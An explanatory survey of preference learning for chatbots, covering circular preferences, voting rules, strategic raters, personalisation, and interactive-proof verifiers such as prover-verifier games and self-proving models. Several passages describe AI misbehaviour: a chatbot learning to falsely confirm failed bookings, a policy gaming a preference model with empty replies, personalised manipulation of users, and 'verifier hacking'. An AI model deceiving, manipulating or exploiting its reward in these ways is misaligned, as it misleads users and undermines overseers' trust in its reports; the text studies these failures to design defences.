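Pásztor and colleagues measured intransitivity in the preference function they used for training. They trained five reward models on 11,826 dialogues in which people had scored responses, with one model each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To compare two responses, they took a majority vote based on the five models' scores, counting simpler and shorter responses as better on the last two qualities. They compared 20 responses to each new prompt, and on 57% of the prompts the majority votes contained at least one cycle.

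This figure is weak evidence of how often a person's preferences are circular. Each of the five voters ranks responses by a score and is therefore consistent, so every circular preference comes from pooling their votes. The voters are also unreliable, since three of them agreed with the human scores on only 59% to 61% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Twenty responses also contain 1,140 sets of three, each of which could form a circle. If coin flips had decided the votes, about a quarter of those sets would be circular, and almost every prompt would have at least one circle. But 43% of prompts had none, so even these noisy, pooled votes were mostly orderly.

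Formenti and colleagues write that pooled human judgements and language-model judges are "routinely intransitive", citing the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work, among others. Neither they nor Pásztor and colleagues tested individual people.

The sum of the three win rates in a circle shows whether pooling could explain it. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in any group of such people the win rates add up to at most 2. This holds even if each person's ranking changes from one comparison to the next. In the population with three equal groups, the sum is exactly 2, so pooling is enough to explain the circle. In the first example, it is 2.1, so some people's own preferences would have to be circular. Distinguishing 2.1 from 2 with reasonable confidence would take more than 200 comparisons of each pair.

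A circle in pooled preferences still matters to a developer who has to train one model for everybody, because no response wins a majority against every alternative. Whether majority rule is fair to people who disagree is a separate question about aggregation. Pooling can also produce a circle within one person. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on brevity and C, A, B on tone. A reader who prefers whichever of two answers is better on more of these qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, without making any mistake.

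Developers need not choose between scores and circles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, train a preference model with both parts:

$$\log\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = r(y) - r(y') + c(y, y'), \qquad c(y, y') = -c(y', y).$$

The first example can be split in this way. A, C and B get scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and each response gets a bonus of 1.0 against the one it beats. A's score is 0.6 higher than C's, but C's bonus leaves A 0.4 behind, which corresponds to A winning 40% of the time. On a benchmark for reward models, the combined model was about 1.2% more accurate than the alternatives when built on one small language model. This small gain suggests that a single score already captures most of what the benchmark tests, though the benchmark did not measure how common circular preferences are.

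### Unbeaten answers that are still bad

A policy can beat every rival without being good, because the payoff counts wins and ignores how much people care about them. In Casper and colleagues' example, the rater sometimes overlooks what is good about a response. One type of response wins 60% of comparisons, but the other type is worth four times as much on average. The Nash policy always produces the first type, so dropping the reward function does not fix this error.

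Treating preferences as the payoff of a game doesn't help with deceived raters either. If 95% of users who see only the chatbot's message prefer a false booking confirmation to an honest report of failure, the false confirmation beats every alternative, and the unregularised Nash policy always lies when a booking fails. With a reference policy that lies after 1% of failed bookings, the regularised policy lies after 48% of them at $\beta = 0.1$ and after 99% at $\beta = 0.05$.

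A win rate has a ceiling. If every user prefers the lie, the Bradley–Terry reward gap can grow without limit and eventually outweigh a KL penalty of any fixed strength. In the game, the two win rates never differ by more than 0.5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy's rate of lying after failures stops at 60%. This ceiling helps when a few unanimous comparisons would otherwise produce extreme rewards, but it only limits the damage from a mistaken preference and doesn't correct the preference itself.

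Pásztor and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the preference model itself. With one setting of the follower's weight in training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat its original version about 85% of the time, by far the leader's best result at that size. It won by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Two of the five voters favoured short, simple answers, so such a reply needed only one more vote to win. After reading the responses, the researchers avoided the failure by choosing another setting, but developers can do this only if they notice that something is wrong.

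### Using a game to find the preference model's errors

Formenti and colleagues argue that preference models may be easier to exploit than reward models. Suppose there are $K$ possible responses and people compare each pair $n$ times. A reward model estimates each response's score from all $K-1$ pairs that include it. A preference model that makes no assumptions estimates each pair's preference from only that pair's $n$ labels, so the bound on its largest error is greater by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. This calculation assumes that a true reward function exists, which favours the reward model. If preferences are circular, the reward model will be wrong however many labels it gets.

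Their remedy is to search for the errors before a policy in training can exploit them. They train five preference models on separate data and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. A leader then writes a response that should keep disagreement low, and a follower, which sees it, writes an alternative that should make disagreement high:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y, y')\big].$$

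Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the five predicted probabilities that $y$ beats $y'$. People would label the comparisons with the highest variance, but in the experiments a language model labelled them instead.

Disagreement among the five models was a moderately good guide to error. On new comparisons, their average prediction matched the stand-in's choice 92% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement, and 59% in the tenth with the most. Training the players made disputed comparisons more common. The researchers set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the untrained players' comparisons exceeded. After training, 34% did. Comparisons that were both above the threshold and wrongly predicted rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of the total.

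The leader's training also seems to affect how well the follower obeys instructions. When Formenti and colleagues kept the leader fixed, the follower satisfied every checkable instruction in 28% of test prompts, compared with 35% when the leader adapted. A follower trained against a fixed leader may learn to cause disagreement by giving answers that ignore the request.

But the method probably does not save human labels. Errors made up 30% of the trained players' disputed comparisons. The untrained players' comparisons were wrong 34% of the time with no selection and about 44% of the time above the threshold, so a developer paying for each label would have found more errors by labelling the untrained players' output. Some of those errors may have been near-ties, which matter less. In most of the errors among the trained players' disputed comparisons, by contrast, the stand-in favoured one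 response by more than four to one. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors makes the preference model harder to exploit.

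## Many people giving feedback, each with aims of their own

When the people a model serves disagree, the way its developer combines their feedback determines whose preferences the model follows. Raters who know this can answer strategically, misreporting their preferences to get a result they like better, as voters do when they abandon a favourite who has no chance.

Suppose three raters are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferred settings are 2, 5 and 8, and each wants the final setting as close as possible to their own. The developer uses the mean of their reports, which is 5 if all three are honest. If the third rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.67. The first rater has the same reason to report 0. If both exaggerate, the mean returns to 5, but the developer thinks that people disagree more than they do.

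The median also gives 5, and the third rater cannot raise it by changing their report. Any report above 5 leaves it unchanged, and a lower one can only move it away from 8. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* and credit the underlying result to Hervé Moulin's 1980 work. The protection depends on a single scale and on raters caring only about how close the result is to the score they prefer. It also fails against fake accounts. If the third rater opens two more accounts and reports 10 from both, the reports are 2, 5, 8, 10 and 10, and the median is 8.

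### What pooled comparisons reward

Standard training pools raters' comparisons without recording who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". The rater's identity is one example. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count,

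$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b),$$

where $A$ is the set of responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, with a response's comparison with itself counted as a tie. The rule takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one:

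$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give every response any score.

Borda's rule is only one of many, and the choice matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

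| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, C gets 25, B 24 and A 20, so C wins despite having the fewest first places. An instant runoff eliminates C and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, so the ranked-pairs method ignores the narrowest one and elects B. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting the reward model. This ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which here produces a three-way tie.

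None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and 20 points to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2 points, but four comparisons out of five favour leaving it out, and the reward model scores including it 1.39 lower than omitting it.

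Pooling does better when opinions vary in the same way about every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone. They don't think stronger preferences should always count for more, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

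Halpern and colleagues study the worst case when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and raters choose by Bradley–Terry with the reward gap multiplied by $\eta$. When $\eta$ is large, raters' choices contain little noise and so reveal little about how strongly they feel. Without a KL penalty, the best policy can then have about $\eta$ times the average reward of the Borda winner, or possibly more. For the Nash policy, the worst ratio is about $\eta/2$, which is the lowest that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person.

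Asking each person more than once helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. If A and B each win half the comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Repeating the question would tell these cases apart, because indifferent people often change their answers, while people with strong preferences rarely do. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences meet certain structural conditions.

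### Predicting the disagreement

Distributional preference learning keeps the pooled data but makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training fits

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range signals that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the score.

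Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. A distributional model, which predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores, did so in 32% of pairs using the average score, but in only 13% using a score near the bottom of the predicted range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, against 68% for the standard model. They tested only reward models, so they did not show that a chatbot trained this way would resist jailbreaks.

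### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem is the best-known result in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. It applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank those two, then it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers have to relax the condition about A and B, and that they should choose a rule openly instead of using Borda's by accident.

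The paper proposes two ways to combine people's judgments within RLHF. A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and developers would combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training a reward model. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, use it to simulate the ratings of a representative sample of the public, and combine those. A more radical proposal is to hold a simulated vote each time a user asks a question. The simulated versions depend on accurately predicting how people would vote, and the paper does not test any of them.

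Near-duplicates are a particular problem for Borda's rule, because a language model can easily produce ten versions of the same answer. Suppose a paraphrase of B joins the example with 23 voters, who split evenly between the two versions. Over its three contests, each version of B gets 35.5 votes, while C gets 35 and A gets 32. B now beats C, although nobody has changed their opinion of the original responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It works if people judge similar responses similarly, but it still requires a definition of "similar".

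Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a more basic failure in reward models of the form $r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of the response's features and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. For Bradley–Terry and a broad class of similar losses, they proved that the fitted model can rank response $b$ above response $a$ even when every rater prefers $a$. It can also fail to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the model could represent such a ranking.

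The first failure arises because all comparisons share the same weights, so it cannot happen when each response's score can be set independently. If $a$ and $b$ have nearly the same features, their comparison barely affects the total loss, and training may set the weights to suit other pairs. Real reward models usually train their features too, though Halpern and colleagues cite a later result that extends the failure to richer models.

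Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that passes both tests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a practical algorithm and reports fewer axiom violations than linear Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data. Fewer violations make a reward model more faithful to the preferences its raters state, but raters may not state their preferences honestly.

### What honesty costs

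Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who care about the final policy and may misreport their preferences. In one of their examples, with everyday labels added here, one rater values only accuracy and another only warmth. Response $a$ scores 0.5 on both qualities, and response $b$ scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. Honest reports give $a$ a total value of 1 and $b$ 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks $a$. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the reported totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the method picks $b$. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

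A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on such methods under these assumptions:

- there are $k$ raters, and each one's reward is a weighted sum of known features;
- each labels a fixed set of comparisons, with Bradley–Terry noise;
- the goal is the highest average reward across raters, $W$.

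Then for any strategyproof method with output $\hat\pi$, there are cases in which

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac{1}{k},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. More data does not help.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or only choose between two fixed options. Suppose a rule always follows the first of ten raters. That rater values response X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while the others value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule picks X, whose average value is 0.1, even though Y's is almost 1. Rules limited to two options do badly when everyone dislikes both.

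The median escapes this limit in the caution example because the raters' preferences have a special structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features. They estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. They assume that policies can adjust the average level of each feature independently, so making answers warmer never has to make them less accurate. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove

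$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{d/n}, \qquad \text{loss of welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are larger when the comparisons provide less information about the policies that matter. Adding raters shrinks the first term of the loss but raises the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

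The first term shrinks because the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, but only if their tastes are fairly balanced. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median stays at 0 and the mean at 0.4 however many people take part. Like Borda's rule, the median would leave out the Pell Grant.

### Payments and weights

A developer can also change what raters gain by lying. Several proposals adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss their report causes to everyone else. In the example with accuracy and warmth, the first rater's lie leaves the second 0.5 worse off, so the first pays 0.5 and ends up with 0.25. If the first rater had been honest, they would have paid nothing and ended up with 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.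 A developer would have to charge raters money and express the value of a chatbot's answers in the same currency.

Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan instead adjust raters' weights over time, giving the most accurate rater more influence and raters an incentive to report honestly. This suits questions with a right answer, but on matters of taste it could penalise someone merely for having unusual preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that the scheme assumes raters want to influence the estimated reward, when they care about how the final system behaves.

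These results all concern incentives to misreport, which Siththaranjan and colleagues take from voting theory and Kleine Buening and colleagues derive from constructed examples. Neither argument rests on observations of real raters. The incentive may often be weak. If one of 1,000 raters exaggerates a score by 2 points, the mean moves by only 0.002, which is hardly worth the trouble for someone paid by the task. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the policy, but only by exploiting a feature that nobody cares about. An organised group, or one person voting on a public chatbot from many accounts, has more to gain.

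### One reward or many

If each person's ratings shape only their own chatbot, the three raters can have settings of 2, 5 and 8, and none of them has a reason to exaggerate. Training a separate model for each user would take far more data than most people provide. A common shortcut is to learn a few shared reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and estimate only how much weight each user gives them:

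$$r_{\text{user}}(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, r_j(x, y).$$

According to Halpern and colleagues, a handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate the weights.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people hold the majority preference on each of three independent matters, such as formality, length and directness, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only about 22% of people. Gârbacea also cites improvements of 15–30% from personalisation on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

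Gârbacea responds to defenders of pooling, who say that current chatbots already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. They also say that a shared standard lets outsiders audit a system and hold its developer to account, which would be much harder if every user had a different standard. Some decisions also affect people other than the user. Someone who wants help with a fraud should not be able to get it by rating refusals badly, so at least part of the reward has to be common to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues discuss a compromise in which different groups have their own systems, but warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might conflict.

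The most serious objection to personalisation is that it makes manipulation easier. A system that has learned which arguments and emotional appeals work on one person can use them, and may gradually shift that person's preferences towards whatever is profitable. It can also keep people comfortable with views they might otherwise have outgrown, an effect similar to the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

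Gârbacea replies that pooled training also influences people, by imposing the majority's norms on everyone, and proposes "bounded personalisation". A chatbot could freely adapt its style, tone and level of detail, but it would need safeguards before adapting on sensitive or value-laden topics, and would have to keep factual accuracy and safety the same for all users. People could inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

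These limits would stop a chatbot from telling each user a different set of facts. They protect less against persuasion, because the chatbot could still adapt its tone and emphasis to each user, and these are among a persuader's main tools. Gârbacea recommends testing personalised systems for manipulation before release, but offers no evidence that the proposed safeguards would prevent it.

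## Rewards from a verifier that questions a prover

A chatbot trained on people's ratings or choices can earn reward by convincing them of something false. An alternative, based on the interactive proofs that computer scientists developed in the 1980s, is to take the reward from a procedure that a stronger agent cannot fool. The stronger agent, called the prover, may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is much weaker, but it asks questions that the prover cannot predict.

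### Completeness and soundness

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the definition to a model that gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ whose correct answer is $F^*(x)$. The verifier $V$ is a fast algorithm that can make random choices. It exchanges messages with the prover, then accepts or rejects the answer. It must have two properties:

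- *Completeness*: some honest prover $P^*$ always convinces $V$ of the correct answer. For every $x$, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts } F^*(x) \text{ from } P^*] = 1$.
- *Soundness*: no prover is likely to convince $V$ of a wrong answer. For every prover $P$, every $x$ and every $y \ne F^*(x)$, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P] \le s$.

The number $s$ is the soundness error. The bound holds even for provers that have read the verifier's code, as long as they cannot see its random choices in advance.

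### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of labelled dots, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A square is not isomorphic to a triangle with an extra dot attached to one corner, although both have four dots and four lines. With thousands of dots, a weak verifier may be unable to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, and nobody knows a kind of short written proof that would establish the difference for every pair. But the verifier can test a prover who claims that they differ:

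1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles that graph's labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks which of the two graphs this was.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A cheating prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$.

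This guarantee depends on a new hidden coin toss in every round. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which people do not do. Occasional lapses do little harm in this example. If the verifier has a 0.1 probability of accidentally revealing the coin in each round, a cheat survives each round with probability 0.55 and all ten with probability 0.0025. But if the verifier reveals the coin in every round, a cheat can always pass.

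### What a lie earns

Suppose the prover is trained with a reward of 1 whenever the verifier accepts. After ten rounds of the graph test, a false claim gets an average reward of less than 0.001. That is still above zero, so a prover with no other way to get reward would make the false claim. A reward of 0.01 for admitting that the graphs are the same is enough to make honesty the better policy.

In the booking example, honest reports of failure earned a rating of 2 and false claims of success earned 5. If the 5 were given only when a verifier accepted the claim, and a rejected claim earned nothing, a lie would earn at most $5s$ on average, where $s$ is the verifier's soundness error. Honesty would then earn more whenever $s$ is below 0.4. With a soundness error of one half, a lie could earn 2.5 on average, which is more than honesty earns, but two independent rounds of the test would reduce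 this to 1.25. These limits hold however persuasive the chatbot is, because $s$ bounds every prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted.

### What a weak verifier can check

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have an interactive proof with a verifier whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes.

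For example, a fast verifier can question a more powerful prover and become almost certain whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Working through every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe. A fast verifier that reads a written proof without asking questions can check answers only for problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller than the class that interactive proofs cover.

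The theorem doesn't limit how much work the honest prover must do. For large classes of problems, later research found proof systems in which the prover is reasonably fast too. A more serious restriction for chatbots is that the claim must be exactly defined. "The airline's records show a ticket in this name" meets that requirement, unlike "this is the best flight for you".

### Learned verifiers and who moves first

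For many claims nobody knows how to write a verifier, so some researchers try to train one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two neural networks together, a prover and a verifier. The verifier's reward increases with the probability it gives to the right answer. The prover always argues for "yes", even when the right answer is "no", and earns $\log q$ when the verifier gives "yes" a probability of $q$. The two therefore cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones.

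Whether this produces a good proof protocol depends on who commits to a policy first. Anil and colleagues compare the possibilities, here with the verifier choosing its policy before it sees the particular claim:

| Who commits first | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Both at once | Yes | No |
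| Prover | No | No |

When the prover leads, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Suppose half of all claims are true and the verifier cannot judge any of them alone. Uninformative messages keep $q$ at one half, which gives the prover an average reward of −0.69. More informative messages lower that average, because a fall in $q$ reduces $\log q$ by more than an equal rise increases it. If the messages fully revealed the truth, the verifier would learn to read them, and $\log q$ would fall without limit on false claims. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of hiding the truth among noise.

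When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, because neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

A verifier that leads can commit to accepting only real proofs, and the prover's best response is to supply one whenever it exists. A verifier whose policy was unsound or incomplete could do better by switching to such a check, so the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. As in Conitzer's game, the leader gains by changing the follower's best response. The verifier must commit before it sees the claim, because otherwise its best policy for each claim is to give the right answer whatever the prover sends, and it learns no method of checking.

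Searching directly for a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues searched for a Nash equilibrium instead, then froze the verifier and checked whether a better prover could fool it. In one test, each picture was a grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to determine the plus sign's colour. It could look at only part of the picture, so the prover gave it a location to look at.

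Anil and colleagues then trained the prover further against the frozen verifier, and searched directly for the most convincing messages. On a scale where 1 means never fooled, the verifier scored 1.0 in the first test and 0.99 in the second. A verifier trained only with a helpful prover scored 0 in both. This is strong evidence that training against an adversary makes a verifier harder to fool, though the task was very easy. Anil and colleagues note that there could also be false proofs that fool the verifier but are hard to find.

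*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the game to language models and includes a trial with people. It relaxes soundness by requiring the verifier to be robust only to provers from the same family of models.

### Neural interactive proofs

In the 2021 game, the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the game's equilibria correspond to valid protocols only under restrictions, such as a prover that never randomises. Without these restrictions, a verifier-leading equilibrium can be an invalid protocol, and a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium.

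They place several games in a common framework and compare what each could prove in theory:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp (the 2021 game) | 1 | One message | NP |
| mac (Merlin–Arthur classifiers) | 2, competing | One message each | MA, which is NP with a randomised verifier |
| debate | 2, competing | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | Many rounds | PSPACE |
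| mnip | 2, unable to talk to each other | Many rounds | NEXP, where written proofs may be exponentially long |

The last two protocols are new, as are their "zero-knowledge" versions, in which the verifier learns the answer but nothing else. A company could use such a protocol to let customers check a model's answers without revealing enough to copy the model. Training for zero knowledge adds a second verifier, which tries to extract information, and a simulator, which tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover. If the simulator succeeds, the conversation revealed nothing beyond the answer.

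In nip, let $\epsilon_c$ be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and $\epsilon_s$ its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. The verifier and prover minimise

$$L^v = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad L^p = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s.$$

The prover and verifier are both rewarded when the verifier accepts a true claim, but the prover is also rewarded when it accepts a false one. A verifier that accepts every claim with the same fixed probability has a completeness error $\epsilon_c$ and soundness error $\epsilon_s$ that sum to 1, so Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if the sum is below 1. They prove that, if any valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria of this game.

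Using worst-case error is essential. A verifier that judges 99% of programs correctly but always misses one kind of bug has an average error of 1% and a worst-case error of 100%, and a prover rewarded for acceptance will learn to write that bug. Ordinary training minimises the average error over a dataset. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this can be enough if the problem is sufficiently regular. Otherwise, they suggest adding an adversary that looks for claims the verifier gets wrong.

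Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on two tasks. The first used 10,000 artificial graphs with about ten dots each, and the verifier had to recognise isomorphic pairs. They made the verifier's network too small to succeed alone. With nip, it learned to do the task almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. This task favours nip because the verifier can use a simple strategy of picking a random dot in one graph and asking the prover for its counterpart in the other. In adp the verifier can't ask questions, and they think the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. In the zero-knowledge version, a stronger penalty for leaking information roughly corresponded to less leakage.

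The second task was to decide whether a Python program matched its description. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had a language model add a subtle bug to one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifiers. The researchers fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on the models' own successful conversations. Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, with nip and mnip improving accuracy the most, by around 11%. Most protocols also reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts, and this share was lowest for mnip.

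Part of that advantage came from how the lone verifier was trained. It learned only from its own correct verdicts and began to reject too many programs. When the researchers replaced some verdicts with the true answers during training, the lone verifier's accuracy rose considerably, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. These replacements also improved every protocol's worst-case results.

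The worst-case measure counts repeated failures against the provers in the experiment, so it is much weaker than soundness against every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these methods do not yet guarantee safety. They also note that the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could later be used on people.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit and colleagues keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. A self-proving model answers a question, then responds to the verifier's questions about its answer. Its verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a question drawn from a typical mix.

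If a model's verifiability is $\beta$ and the verifier's soundness error is $s$, at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of the model's answers must be correct, because wrong answers can add at most $s$ to the acceptance rate. More usefully, a user can run the verifier on a single answer. A model that scores 90% on algebra tests may still get a particular user's question wrong, but the verifier will probably reject the wrong answer.

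Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. In a lecture on the subject, Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, uses 92 and 78. The model answers 2 and gives the numbers −11 and 13 as a proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both numbers, and that

$$-11 \times 92 + 13 \times 78 = 2.$$

Any common divisor of 92 and 78 must also divide the left-hand side, so it cannot be larger than 2. No wrong answer can pass this test, so its soundness error is zero.

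There are two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model produces its own conversations, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. RLVF uses the policy-gradient update from COACH, with the verifier's decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) in place of the trainer's feedback. On average, this update moves the model in the direction that raises its verifiability fastest.

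A model that never convinces the verifier learns nothing from RLVF, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning.

In Amit and colleagues' experiment, they used transcript learning to train a language model with about 6 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training data | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
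| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the greatest common divisor. Without these steps, 38.5% of the answers were correct but unproved, and a user who relied on the verifier would have had to discard those answers. An ordinary program solves this problem instantly, so the experiment shows only that a small model can learn to prove its answers.

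Developers now widely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for mathematics and coding. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of RLVF with an added KL penalty. According to Paradise, the first large application of RLVR, in 2024, gave an 8-billion-parameter model higher scores in mathematics and instruction-following than a leading method that trains on preferences.

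But Paradise adds that the verifiers in use have rarely been provably sound. Much of this training compares the final answer with an answer key, so a lucky guess earns full reward, and users with new questions have no key to check against. He lists "verifier hacking", where the model exploits an unsound verifier, among the open problems.

### Proof assistants

Lean is a proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code, and a small fixed program checks every step. Checking a Lean proof is the simplest kind of interactive proof, because the prover sends one message and the verifier sends none. The soundness error is zero unless the checker has a bug. Amit and colleagues count models trained to write Lean proofs as self-proving models.

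In that case, a program computes the reward. In *ProofNet++* (2025), for example, a proof step earns 1 if a formal checker accepts it and −1 otherwise. The paper claims that this prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. Apart from bugs, the claim is right for the formal statement itself, because confident prose can't make a checker accept an invalid step and nobody's beliefs or moods affect the result.

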